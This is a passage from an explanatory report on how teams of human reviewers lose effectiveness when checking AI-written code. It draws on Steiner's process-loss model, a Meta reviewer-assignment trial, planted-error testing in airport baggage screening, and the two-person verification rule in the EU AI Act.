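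The more recent survey suggests the same thing. Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were more likely to report doing this, but the correlation was weak (0.24), and the survey can't show which caused which.

### Three borderline cases

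A reviewer who works alone may still be part of a group, or may wrongly believe they are. The table applies the conditions for process loss to a reviewer who expects a later check, one whose manager signs off without reading the work, and one who uses an AI assistant.

| The reviewer | Do others contribute? | Does the reviewer think so? | Is work divided or combined? | Possible process loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
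| Works alone and knows it | No | No | No | None |
| Expects a later check, which takes place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both kinds |
| Expects a later check, which never takes place | No | Yes | No | Motivation |
| Knows that the manager signs without reading | No | No | No | None |
| Thinks that the manager reads the change | No | Yes | No | Motivation |
| Uses an AI assistant | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Coordination, perhaps motivation |

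A reviewer whose work goes on to a colleague for another check belongs to a panel, even if the two never meet. It is more troubling when a reviewer wrongly believes that a later check exists. Suppose an engineer approves changes on Friday thinking that another team tests them on Monday, but that team stopped testing months ago. If the engineer then catches 50% of bugs instead of 60%, nobody catches the rest. Two real reviewers who both eased off to 50% would together still catch 75%, if they missed bugs independently.

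The evidence is mixed on whether people ease off when someone else will check after them. The first checkers in Cymek's experiments worked as hard as people working alone, but less experienced nurses loafed most when they checked first.

The manager's signature means the change has two reviewers on paper, but an interviewee in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" proposed changes. If the manager can't read code, the engineer is effectively a lone reviewer, and the panel's potential is the engineer's 60%.

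Suppose the manager could also catch 60% of bugs, and would read the code if nobody else did, but leaves it to the engineer. The panel's potential is 84%, and its result of 60% reflects a motivation loss of 24 percentage points. The loss comes from the manager, so it occurs even if the engineer works as carefully as ever. But if the manager would sign unread changes even when solely responsible, perhaps for lack of time, sharing the task has caused no loss. The only way to tell which is true is to observe how the manager reviews alone.

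If an AI assistant's comments can change the verdict, the assistant contributes to the review, and the engineer has to combine its comments with their own judgement. Coordination loss can then occur, for example if the engineer dismisses a correct warning. Motivation loss is possible only if the engineer treats the assistant as a partner rather than a tool.

An assistant doesn't always give the reviewer a new point of view. Some participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment asked the agent that had written the code to check it or to write the tests. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because different AI models often make the same mistakes.

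### Could any shortfall count as process loss?

One could object that the model should cover lone reviewers too, and Steiner's wording offers some support. Lampridis writes in *Group Performance and Group Productivity* that Steiner's 1972 theory dealt with how well a group or an individual performs a task, and that by "process" he meant people's "individual or collective actions". On this view, an engineer who catches 90% of bugs when rested but 60% when tired has a process loss of 30 percentage points.

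The 30 points are real, and researchers can measure them by testing the same engineer in both states. But calling them process loss would remove the comparison with working alone, which researchers use to separate the effects of a group from everything else that makes people miss errors.

Suppose two tired engineers would each catch 60% of bugs alone, and together they catch 80%. If their misses are independent, their potential is 84%, so working as a group loses them four percentage points. If their potential were instead based on their rested performance of 90% each, it would be 99%, and their "process loss" would be 19 points. But 15 of those points come from fatigue, and would be lost even if the two worked separately and someone merged their notes perfectly.

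The broader definition would also encourage managers to choose the wrong remedy. A team can reduce process loss by tracing each member's misses or agreeing who reads what, but these steps don't help a lone reviewer who doesn't know Go or doesn't have enough time.

Skitka's crew experiment, in which a second person made no significant difference to errors, also tested remedies for individuals. Participants who had automation bias explained to them followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Merely telling participants they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, and no kind of training reduced how many unannounced events they missed.

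*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further remedies for individuals, including teaching them which kinds of errors to expect, moving them between tasks to prevent fatigue, and assigning reviewers who have the expertise to evaluate the output. Planting known errors can show when a person's judgement is slipping. Some of these measures would also help a panel, since its members can be tired or lack knowledge too.

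A second reviewer can still help someone who has been working alone. If two people each fixed 39% of the hidden defects in the Python tasks, and their failures were independent, they would fix 63% between them. The real figure would probably be lower because some defects were hard for nearly everyone. Participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in the easiest task but only 8% in the hardest. A second person would raise the potential above what one reviewer can achieve, but would also make it possible for the two to fall short of that potential because of how they work together.

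## Does it apply to reviewers who share a queue but work at different times?

Steiner's model applies to a shared queue, but the losses occur across the whole queue more than in any single change. Many teams put AI-written changes in one list, and each engineer takes the next change when they have time. Usually only one person reads each change, so the engineers can't interfere with each other's reading. But they share responsibility for emptying the list, and if two of them read the same change while another change waits for a week, the team achieves less than it could.

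### Three kinds of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, meaning ways one person's work or result depends on another's. He was writing about the parts of an organisation, but his scheme also fits reviewers.

Interdependence is pooled when people work separately but contribute to the same result, like engineers who take different changes from one backlog. It is sequential when one person can start only after another has finished, as when a second reviewer waits for the first. It is reciprocal when each person's output becomes the other's input, which happens when reviewers discuss a change or an author revises one after each round of comments.

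Thompson paired each kind of interdependence with a way of coordinating. Pooled work needs standard rules, sequential work needs a plan, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people adapt to each other. Reviewers who share a queue can therefore coordinate largely through rules, such as "claim a change before you start reading it".

Engineers who never discuss a change can't talk a colleague out of a correct objection or spend hours reaching agreement. But they also don't pool what each of them knows, which lowers their potential, so a bug they miss for that reason isn't process loss.

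### What can go wrong in a queue

Suppose five engineers each pick one of 20 waiting changes at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. If they pick at random, they read about 4.5 different changes on average. If they all start at the top of the list, all five read the same change.

Suppose each change contains one serious bug, and each engineer catches 60% of bugs. Five engineers who read different changes catch three bugs on average, while five who read the same change catch one at most. The shortfall is a coordination loss, even though all five worked alone and as hard as they could.

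Context can also be lost when one reviewer takes over from another. If one engineer checks half of a change on Friday and a colleague takes over on Monday without notes, the colleague may recheck the first half or wrongly assume the second half is done.

Reviewers can also lose motivation, since loafing requires only the belief that someone else is responsible too. When a change belongs to the whole team, every member can believe this.

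### Naming one person at Meta

The best field evidence comes from Meta, where engineers can send a code change to a whole team instead of a particular reviewer. Each member may then think, "someone else will probably review this", as Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) put it in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. They suspected that the bystander effect, the diffusion of responsibility seen among witnesses to emergencies, was slowing these reviews.

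To test this, they split 12,500 authors evenly into two groups in spring 2023. When authors in the control group assigned a change only to a team, the change went to that team as usual. For authors in the other group, Meta's software also named one person, picked at random from its top three candidates. It ranked candidates mainly by how long they had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had received.

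Naming a person cut time in review by 11.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Time in review includes the wait for a reviewer and the time reviewers spend on the change, but not the time its author spends reworking it. For a change that would otherwise be in review for ten hours, this saves about 70 minutes.

The researchers also checked for side effects and found no significant difference in how long reviewers looked at each change (p = 0.37), so there was no sign that they rushed. One developer worried that naming a reviewer would take that person away from other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer during the trial. Meta then adopted the method for all changes that authors had assigned only to a team.

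The Meta trial measured delay, not the number of errors reviewers caught. A reviewer who starts sooner doesn't necessarily find more bugs, and time spent with a page open is a poor measure of attention, as the circuit-board experiment suggested. The trial also predates today's coding agents, though the problem of deciding who should start is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### Why a whole team can be slower than one person

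A team has more people who could start on a change, so one might expect it to be faster. Suppose a named reviewer has a 20% chance of starting in any given hour. A team of five would be just as fast if each member independently had a chance of only 4.4%:

1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵ ≈ 0.20

Such a team is slower only if each member's chance of starting falls by more than three quarters. People who shared a monitoring task in the 2016 Berlin experiment made only 25% fewer checks. The difference may be partly because an engineer who leaves a change in the queue can tell themselves it will still get reviewed, whereas in the Berlin experiment the chance to make a check passed within seconds.

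Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible explanation. The software named people who often reviewed the author's work, and they may have been quicker than the average team member anyway. Without a name, team members may also have held back because they didn't know who understood the code best, which would be a coordination loss. The trial can't separate these explanations, but a trial that named a random team member instead of one of the best candidates would help.

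Inviting several reviewers by name doesn't guarantee a response. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) covers four open-source projects in which contributors did this. The share of changes with at least one invited reviewer who never responded ranged from 16% in LibreOffice to 66% in Android. None of the invited reviewers responded to about 13% of changes in Android and 7% in LibreOffice, compared with 1% to 2% in the other two projects.

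Changes with more invited reviewers also had more reviewers who didn't respond. This would happen even if group size had no effect on anyone's behavior, so it isn't evidence of diffusion. If each person independently ignores 30% of invitations, the chance that at least one person doesn't respond is 30% with one invited reviewer and 83% with five. To show diffusion, researchers would have to find that each person responds less often when more people are invited. Even then, some might not respond because a colleague had already finished the review.

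### Do people review AI-written changes?

Often there is no trace of a human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%. People had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

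These figures don't show that people neglect code because an AI wrote it. The table covers only projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes.

| Who reviewed the change | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI agents | 41% | 35% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

People took part in about 30% of reviews in the first column and 31% in the second, counting changes without any review. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. So a person can comment on a change without evaluating the code.

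Conversely, someone may have read and approved a change without leaving a comment. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these approvals from changes that nobody read.

Even a change that nobody read isn't necessarily a process loss, because it may belong to a lone developer. If five maintainers each left it to the others but would have read it if solely responsible, the failure is a motivation loss. The records don't show who thought they were responsible, so we can't use them to distinguish the two cases.

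### Too much work or poor teamwork?

A third possibility is that the maintainers had no time. Overload is a shortage of capacity, so it lowers the potential productivity of a team as well as that of a lone reviewer.

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), an analysis of online discussions among developers, one team reported getting 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has two hours a day for reviewing, and a careful review takes 40 minutes. Together they can read 18 pull requests a day, so 12 go unread even with perfect teamwork. If they read three pull requests twice, they read only 15 different ones, a process loss of three that better coordination could recover.

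Overload is easy to mistake for loafing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research finding that some reviewers approved code without reading it because they were too busy and couldn't decline the request.

Developers' own reports suggest that AI has made overload worse without clearly affecting coordination. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* includes a survey at a large software company in summer 2026. Among developers who could compare their work before and after AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows two likely signs of overload, then two possible signs of poor coordination.

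| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Wanted to review a change but found it no longer needed a review | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Wanted to review a change but it went in without their review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

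The first two problems had become significantly more common, but the last two had not. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each comparison question, so the survey could have missed a modest rise in coordination problems. It is also weak evidence about loafing, because people tend not to report easing off.

In a trial at Meta with 28,000 authors, Rigby and colleagues tried to spread reviews more evenly by moving less busy candidates higher in the list of suggested reviewers. The top-ranked candidate's workload fell by about 18%, but time in review did not change significantly. In another trial, naming one person to review changes assigned only to a team did reduce time in review, which suggests that unclear responsibility caused some of the delay there. The two trials are only loosely comparable because they covered different kinds of assignment, and authors could ignore the suggestions.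 A similar tool at Microsoft cut review times by 14% to 21%, so workload matters in some companies.

### When everyone skips the same change

Overloaded reviewers have to choose what to read. In the summer 2026 survey, 57% of developers said they had become more selective about what they examined within a change, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could add most. 41% looked a change over before deciding whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it. Some interviewees in *Level Up!* considered how thoroughly others had already reviewed a change. That may be a sensible use of scarce time, but it can become free riding if the earlier reviews were careless.

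Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Of these, 78% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Before starting on an AI-written change, two thirds wanted it to pass its automatic tests and 57% wanted a clear description. About half were more likely to postpone or skip very large changes that the author hadn't divided into parts. Only 13% said they left AI-written changes until last.

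Each of these choices may be reasonable, but together they can leave some changes unread. Suppose six reviewers each skip half of the large changes. If they choose independently, all six skip the same change less than 2% of the time. But if they all skip anything over 1,000 lines, nobody reads those changes, which is the same problem a shared blind spot can cause. The team then has a coordination loss if it spends its time on trivial changes while dangerous ones wait.

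### Who owns the code?

When an AI agent writes a change, a reviewer may not know whom to ask about it. Rahman and colleagues found that 42% of the people they surveyed wanted evidence, before they started reviewing, that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Nearly half were more likely to put off a change to unfamiliar code if it came without context or reasons. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when an author hasn't explained a change, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it.

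The same 239 people compared AI-written and human-written changes in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Unclear ownership was a prominent reason to pause a review for 29% of them if an AI had written the change, and for 15% if a person had. To check complicated logic, 50% would ask for clarification if an AI had written the change, and 71% if a person had. So reviewers seem to get less information from the author's handover when an AI wrote the code.

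Respondents also chose how to deal with a part of a change that was probably right but that they couldn't verify in time. If an AI had written it, 44% would block the change until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 19% if a person had. Few would ask another reviewer: 17% for AI-written code and 11% for human-written code, a difference that could be due to chance. These are questionnaire answers, and busy reviewers may behave differently.

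Developers broadly agree that the person who submits a change owns it, a view Baltes and colleagues quote as "It's not AI's code, it's my code". But in the summer 2026 survey, 24% of reviewers said that at least half the time they encountered an author who couldn't explain or justify a change. Reviewers also reported a change over time, with 49% saying this had become more common and 26% saying it had become less common.

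An author and a reviewer work in sequence, so the author's own check is the first of two. If authors skip testing their code because a reviewer will read it, that is a motivation loss. One person interviewed for *Level Up!* complained of authors who pass on an agent's work and expect "other people to be the checks and balances". But the survey found no significant rise in how often reviewers found problems that authors should have caught, so it isn't clear that this has become more common.

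Baltes and colleagues describe the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which each author gains by using up reviewers' limited time. They searched for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", so their sample is full of people with complaints, but the incentive is easy to see. An author who skips a 20-minute check may add an hour to a reviewer's work. The extra hour is overload if we count only the reviewers as the group, but process loss if we include the authors, because the group has spent an hour on something a member could have done in 20 minutes.

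### Copying colleagues who don't check

Engineers who share a queue can often see how quickly their colleagues approve changes. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated what might happen if people copied such behaviour. The simulation had 400 people who each repeatedly solved a task themselves, accepted an AI's answer or checked it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, they checked 29% of the time. Checking fell to as low as 0.2% when people were more strongly influenced by seeing others accept answers unchecked.

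The simulation contains no field data, and Biswas designed it so that people tend to copy their colleagues. The result shows that this tendency could be enough to stop people checking, but not that it has done so in any real team.

Copying also differs from free riding, in which a reviewer skips a check because colleagues are checking. The simulated people skipped checks because their colleagues were skipping them. Both could occur at once in a real queue. But the simulated people had no shared result, so their failures don't count as process loss in Steiner's sense.

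### Which losses can each arrangement suffer?

The table lists losses that a team may have. Overload can affect any of these arrangements, but it isn't in the table because it lowers a team's potential rather than causing a process loss.

| Arrangement | Interdependence | Possible coordination losses | Possible motivation losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything and knows it | None | None | None |
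| Each change has one named reviewer | Pooled | Some reviewers fall behind while others have time to spare | Taking less care because managers see only the team's total |
| A team takes changes from a shared queue | Pooled | Nobody claims a change, or two people read it without meaning to | Waiting for a colleague to claim it |
| Two people read the same change separately | Pooled | A verdict gets lost or the team combines the verdicts wrongly | Relying on the other reader |
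| A second reviewer sees the first one's verdict | Sequential | Delays, missing context, giving the first verdict too much weight | Relying on the first reviewer, or on the second to catch what the first misses |
| An author revises a change after each review | Reciprocal | The author misunderstands or overlooks comments | Leaving checks to the reviewer |
| Reviewers discuss a change until they agree | Reciprocal | Facts go unmentioned, correct objections fail, agreement takes too long | Letting others do the reading or the arguing |

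## How can a review team be set up so that extra reviewers help?

A team has to find out which process losses it suffers before it can choose a remedy. It can't find them in its approval log, because a bug that everyone missed leaves no entry. The panel's hit rate is also of little use until the team knows what the same people would catch alone.

### Measuring a team's process loss

Suppose engineers review AI-written changes in pairs, and one objection is enough to reject a change. They could measure their process loss as follows:

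1. Collect changes that are almost certainly sound, plant one realistic bug in some of them, and keep a list of the bugs.
2. Split the changes at random into a solo set and a panel set with the same share of bugs.
3. Give each change in the solo set to two engineers, without telling either that a colleague is reading it too.
4. Have pairs review the panel set as they normally would, but record each member's verdict before they settle on a decision.
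5. Log each person's hits, false alarms and time.
6. Merge the two lists for each change in the solo set. The share of bugs that appear on at least one list is an estimate of the potential, which the team can compare with what the pairs achieved.

The engineers should agree to the test beforehand, since it involves hiding things from them. Someone also has to examine each apparent false alarm, because a change without a planted bug may contain a real one.

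The numbers in this table are invented. Two teams have each planted 100 bugs in each set.

| Bugs found, of 100 | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, solely responsible | 60 | 60 |
| Two solo engineers, lists merged (potential) | 84 | 70 |
| One member of a pair | 45 | 60 |
| At least one member of a pair | 70 | 70 |
| Rejected by the pair in the end | 68 | 68 |

In both teams, an engineer alone catches 60 bugs and a pair stops 68, when two independent reviewers should stop 84. A manager who knew only the first and last rows couldn't tell that the teams have different problems.

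Team A has a process loss of 16 bugs. It misses 14 of them because its members find less when they share the check, which suggests reduced effort. In the other two cases, someone noticed the bug but the pair approved the change anyway. Team B's members find as much together as alone, and its process loss is two. Team B could not have found the other 14 bugs it missed, because its members have the same blind spots.

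If Team A's members tried as hard together as they do alone, the team could stop about 82 bugs. Team B would gain nothing from trying harder, but it could stop 83 if it added an automatic payment test that caught half of the 30 bugs neither member finds.

Even with 100 bugs per set, the 95% margin of error on each team's process loss is about 12 or 13 points either way, so Team A could be confident that it had a loss, but Team B could not. With 25 bugs per set, the margin would be about twice as wide, and even Team A's loss might be due to chance.

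Planting that many bugs at a realistic rate takes a long time. If 3% of changes contain a bug, the team needs about 3,300 changes in each set. At 20%, it needs only 500, but people notice more errors when errors are common. The comparison between the sets would still be fair at the higher rate, though it might understate loafing that occurs because most changes normally contain no bug. Engineers who know about the test may also try harder in both sets.

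### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports have long planted errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

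Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones, so they measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

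| Reliability | Suitable for | Planted threats needed per screener, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the individual | 214 |
| 0.9 | The same, ideally | 481 |

The number of planted threats needed for a reliable score rose as the screeners improved, because people who find nearly everything are hard to tell apart. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, more than any of them saw. Code reviewers may differ more in skill than trained screeners do, in which case fewer planted bugs would be enough. Ten would still be too few, because an engineer who finds six of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

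Scores on planted threats also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 tests, the airport sent people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs, and screeners found 79% of them. Buser and colleagues' results imply that a screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation above average would have found about 85%. Hit rates were higher for planted threats than for real objects, so the scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

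One reason may be that some planted threats look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners inspect 600 of these images, with and without the threat. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The effect was small. Without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. A bug that an engineer plants by hand in AI-written code might likewise stand out.

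Planted errors take little of the reviewers' time. Suppose a review lasts five minutes and 3% of changes contain a planted bug. Reviewing 1,000 changes takes about 83 hours, and rereading the affected changes without the planted bugs adds at most two and a half hours. It takes longer to invent the bugs and replace them before reviewers learn to recognise them. The team also needs a safeguard to stop planted bugs that reviewers miss from going live. Airports don't need one, because the bombs they plant in screening tests are only pictures.

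Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software planted nothing in it. An engineer who reports a suspicious line and learns that it wasn't planted could make the same mistake.

The airport data show that planted errors can measure individual performance. The study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it can't show whether being measured makes people more careful. The software also couldn't count false alarms, because it recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, including many rejected for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

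### Matching the remedy to the cause

The measurements point to different remedies.

| What the team finds | Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch fewer bugs when they share a check | Reduced effort | Trace each person's hits and misses | Planting bugs |
| Second reviewers catch fewer bugs when they can see an approval | Lost independence | Hide the first verdict | Rereading changes that the first reviewer rejected |
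| Some changes wait or go unread while reviewers have time | Nobody feels responsible | Name one owner | That person may be busy |
| Solo reviewers miss the same bugs | Shared blind spots | Add different tools or expertise | Finding and paying for them |
| Someone notices a bug but the change goes through | Objections don't count for enough | Block the change until someone answers the objection | More delays over false alarms |

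Some of these remedies have stronger evidence than others. Individual feedback eliminated loafing in one pair of monitoring experiments in Berlin, and naming a reviewer reduced delays in a large trial at Meta, though the trial didn't count errors. The evidence for hiding the first verdict is weaker. Among nurses, independent double checks worked better than single checks, but nobody directly compared them with double checks in which the second nurse could see the first nurse's result. An AI devil's advocate might help a team consider objections, but there is little evidence for it.

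Holding people accountable doesn't always prevent reduced effort. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed, and varied how accountable the pilots were. The differences in accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

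The pilots may have already felt responsible, whatever the experimenters told them, while the Berlin students had little reason to care until someone promised to score them individually. If so, accountability helps when sharing a task has weakened people's sense of responsibility. That condition fits Team A better than it fits Team B or a reviewer who works alone.

A team needs to count both the bugs a reviewer catches and the false alarms they raise. A reviewer judged only by missed bugs can get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and one judged only by speed can approve everything. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on planted threats, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. Most software teams could plant only a handful of bugs, so giving each engineer a private score seems safer than tying a bonus to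 it.

### A second reviewer or twice the time?

A second reviewer roughly doubles the total time spent on a check, so a fair comparison would give a single reviewer twice as long. None of the human experiments described so far did this. Pairs who beat single reviewers may have done so only because they spent more time in total.

The better choice depends on why the first reading misses errors. In the table, one reading catches 60 of every 100 bugs. In the rows about gaps in knowledge, the reviewer wouldn't recognise 30 of the 40 missed bugs however long they looked.

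| Why the first reading misses bugs | Same person reads again | Second person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention only | 84% | 84% |
| Mostly gaps in knowledge, which the second person shares | 69% | 69% |
| Mostly gaps in knowledge, but the second person's are unrelated | 69% | 84% |
| The same, but both people ease off because they share the check | 69% | 69% |

A second reviewer helps only in the third row, where the two reviewers know different things and both keep trying. In the last row, sharing the check lowers each person's hit rate from 60% to 44%, which cancels the whole advantage.

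The table overstates the benefit of rereading, because it treats the second reading as if it were the first. Someone who has just decided that a function is safe may skim it the second time. The table also overstates the benefit of adding a second person, because it leaves out the time that person needs to understand the change. If that takes ten minutes, one engineer with an hour has 50 minutes left for checking, while two engineers with half an hour each have 40 between them.

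The closest evidence comes from AI, and it is mixed on whether a second pass by the same model helps. On arithmetic, where a second attempt can correct a slip, copies of a small language model improved about as much by revising their own answers as by reading each other's. Litvak had AI reviewers look for planted errors in papers, a task closer to review. The same reviewers found nothing new when they were run on the same papers again, but different systems found errors that the best one had missed.

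Allowing people more time may not be enough. Cymek's letter search had no time limit, yet people working alone stopped before they had found half of the letters. A team that wants the same person to read an output twice should probably schedule the second reading.

A review team should perhaps also schedule a break. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, to keep their performance from declining. But according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over that time. The limit is therefore weak evidence about how long an engineer can review well.

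A team could settle the question by adding to the measurement a third set of changes, where one engineer reads each change twice, on different days. If two readings by one engineer catch as many bugs as a pair does, the team doesn't need the second person for finding bugs.

### Does the EU AI Act require two judgements or two signatures?

The law sometimes requires more than one reviewer. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

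The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of high-risk systems. Even then, police forces, border guards, and migration and asylum authorities can be exempt if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate for them.

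For a review panel, this is a "reject if anyone objects" rule, since either person can block a match. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 100 visitors to people on a list of banned fans, and a trained guard rejects 60% of wrong matches. If two guards judge separately and make independent mistakes, 16 of the 100 visitors are wrongly turned away. If the second guard signs whatever the first has confirmed, 40 are turned away. With two careful guards, the number would probably be between 16 and 40, because the wrongly matched visitors are likely to look like the banned fans, and a face that fools one guard may fool the other.

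"Separately verified" most naturally means that each guard has to examine the match, so signing without looking would break the rule. But the wording doesn't require the organisation to hide the first guard's verdict from the second, so the second guard could look briefly, agree, and still comply.

The rules on evidence are even looser. According to *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act (as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu), the two people may include the system's operator, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Under the same recital, it "could be sufficient" for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Those logs have to identify the people who verified the result, under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, but the names alone would not show whether the second guard had studied the faces for a minute or clicked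 at once.

So the Act appears to require two judgements but allow a record that could be little more than two signatures. The children's hospital had a similar rule requiring double checks for many medicines, but only about 1% of those doses got an independent check.

It is still unclear how strictly courts and regulators will read the article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) left guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements for later, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An organisation that wants reviewers to check each match, not just sign off on it, could hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, log how long each person looked, and include some pairs of faces that it knows don't match.

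### Giving each person something different to check

Research on human oversight of AI focuses more on dividing the work among reviewers than on having them repeat it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which "one or more people" monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

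The framework has three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone watches results over many cases and redesigns or retrains the system if they drift. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. For example, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while a clinical safety officer watches for a rising error rate across the hospital.

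Giving reviewers different things to check makes oversight a divisible task in Steiner's terms, and it can raise a group's potential more than repeating the same check does. In one of the framework's examples, an AI scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager can notice that bad audio has spoiled one applicant's transcript. But noticing that the AI marks down applicants whose first language isn't English requires comparing hundreds of scores, so a second hiring manager would miss this just as the first would.

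But people with different jobs can still leave work to each other. When the researchers wrote down who was responsible for what in the hiring example, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. In their air traffic control example, oversight may also fail if the controller's and supervisor's separate responsibilities aren't clear.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight arrangements, including whether individuals or teams do the overseeing, but they give no rule for choosing between the two. They tried the template on four fields and found that it exposed gaps, but they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors as a result. They acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether oversight works.

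Workshops in which people tried checking an AI's work suggest that dividing the task could also help motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted clear responsibilities and a chance to talk to other overseers.

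A team can hide reviewers' verdicts from one another and still have them compare notes, if each reviewer records a verdict first.
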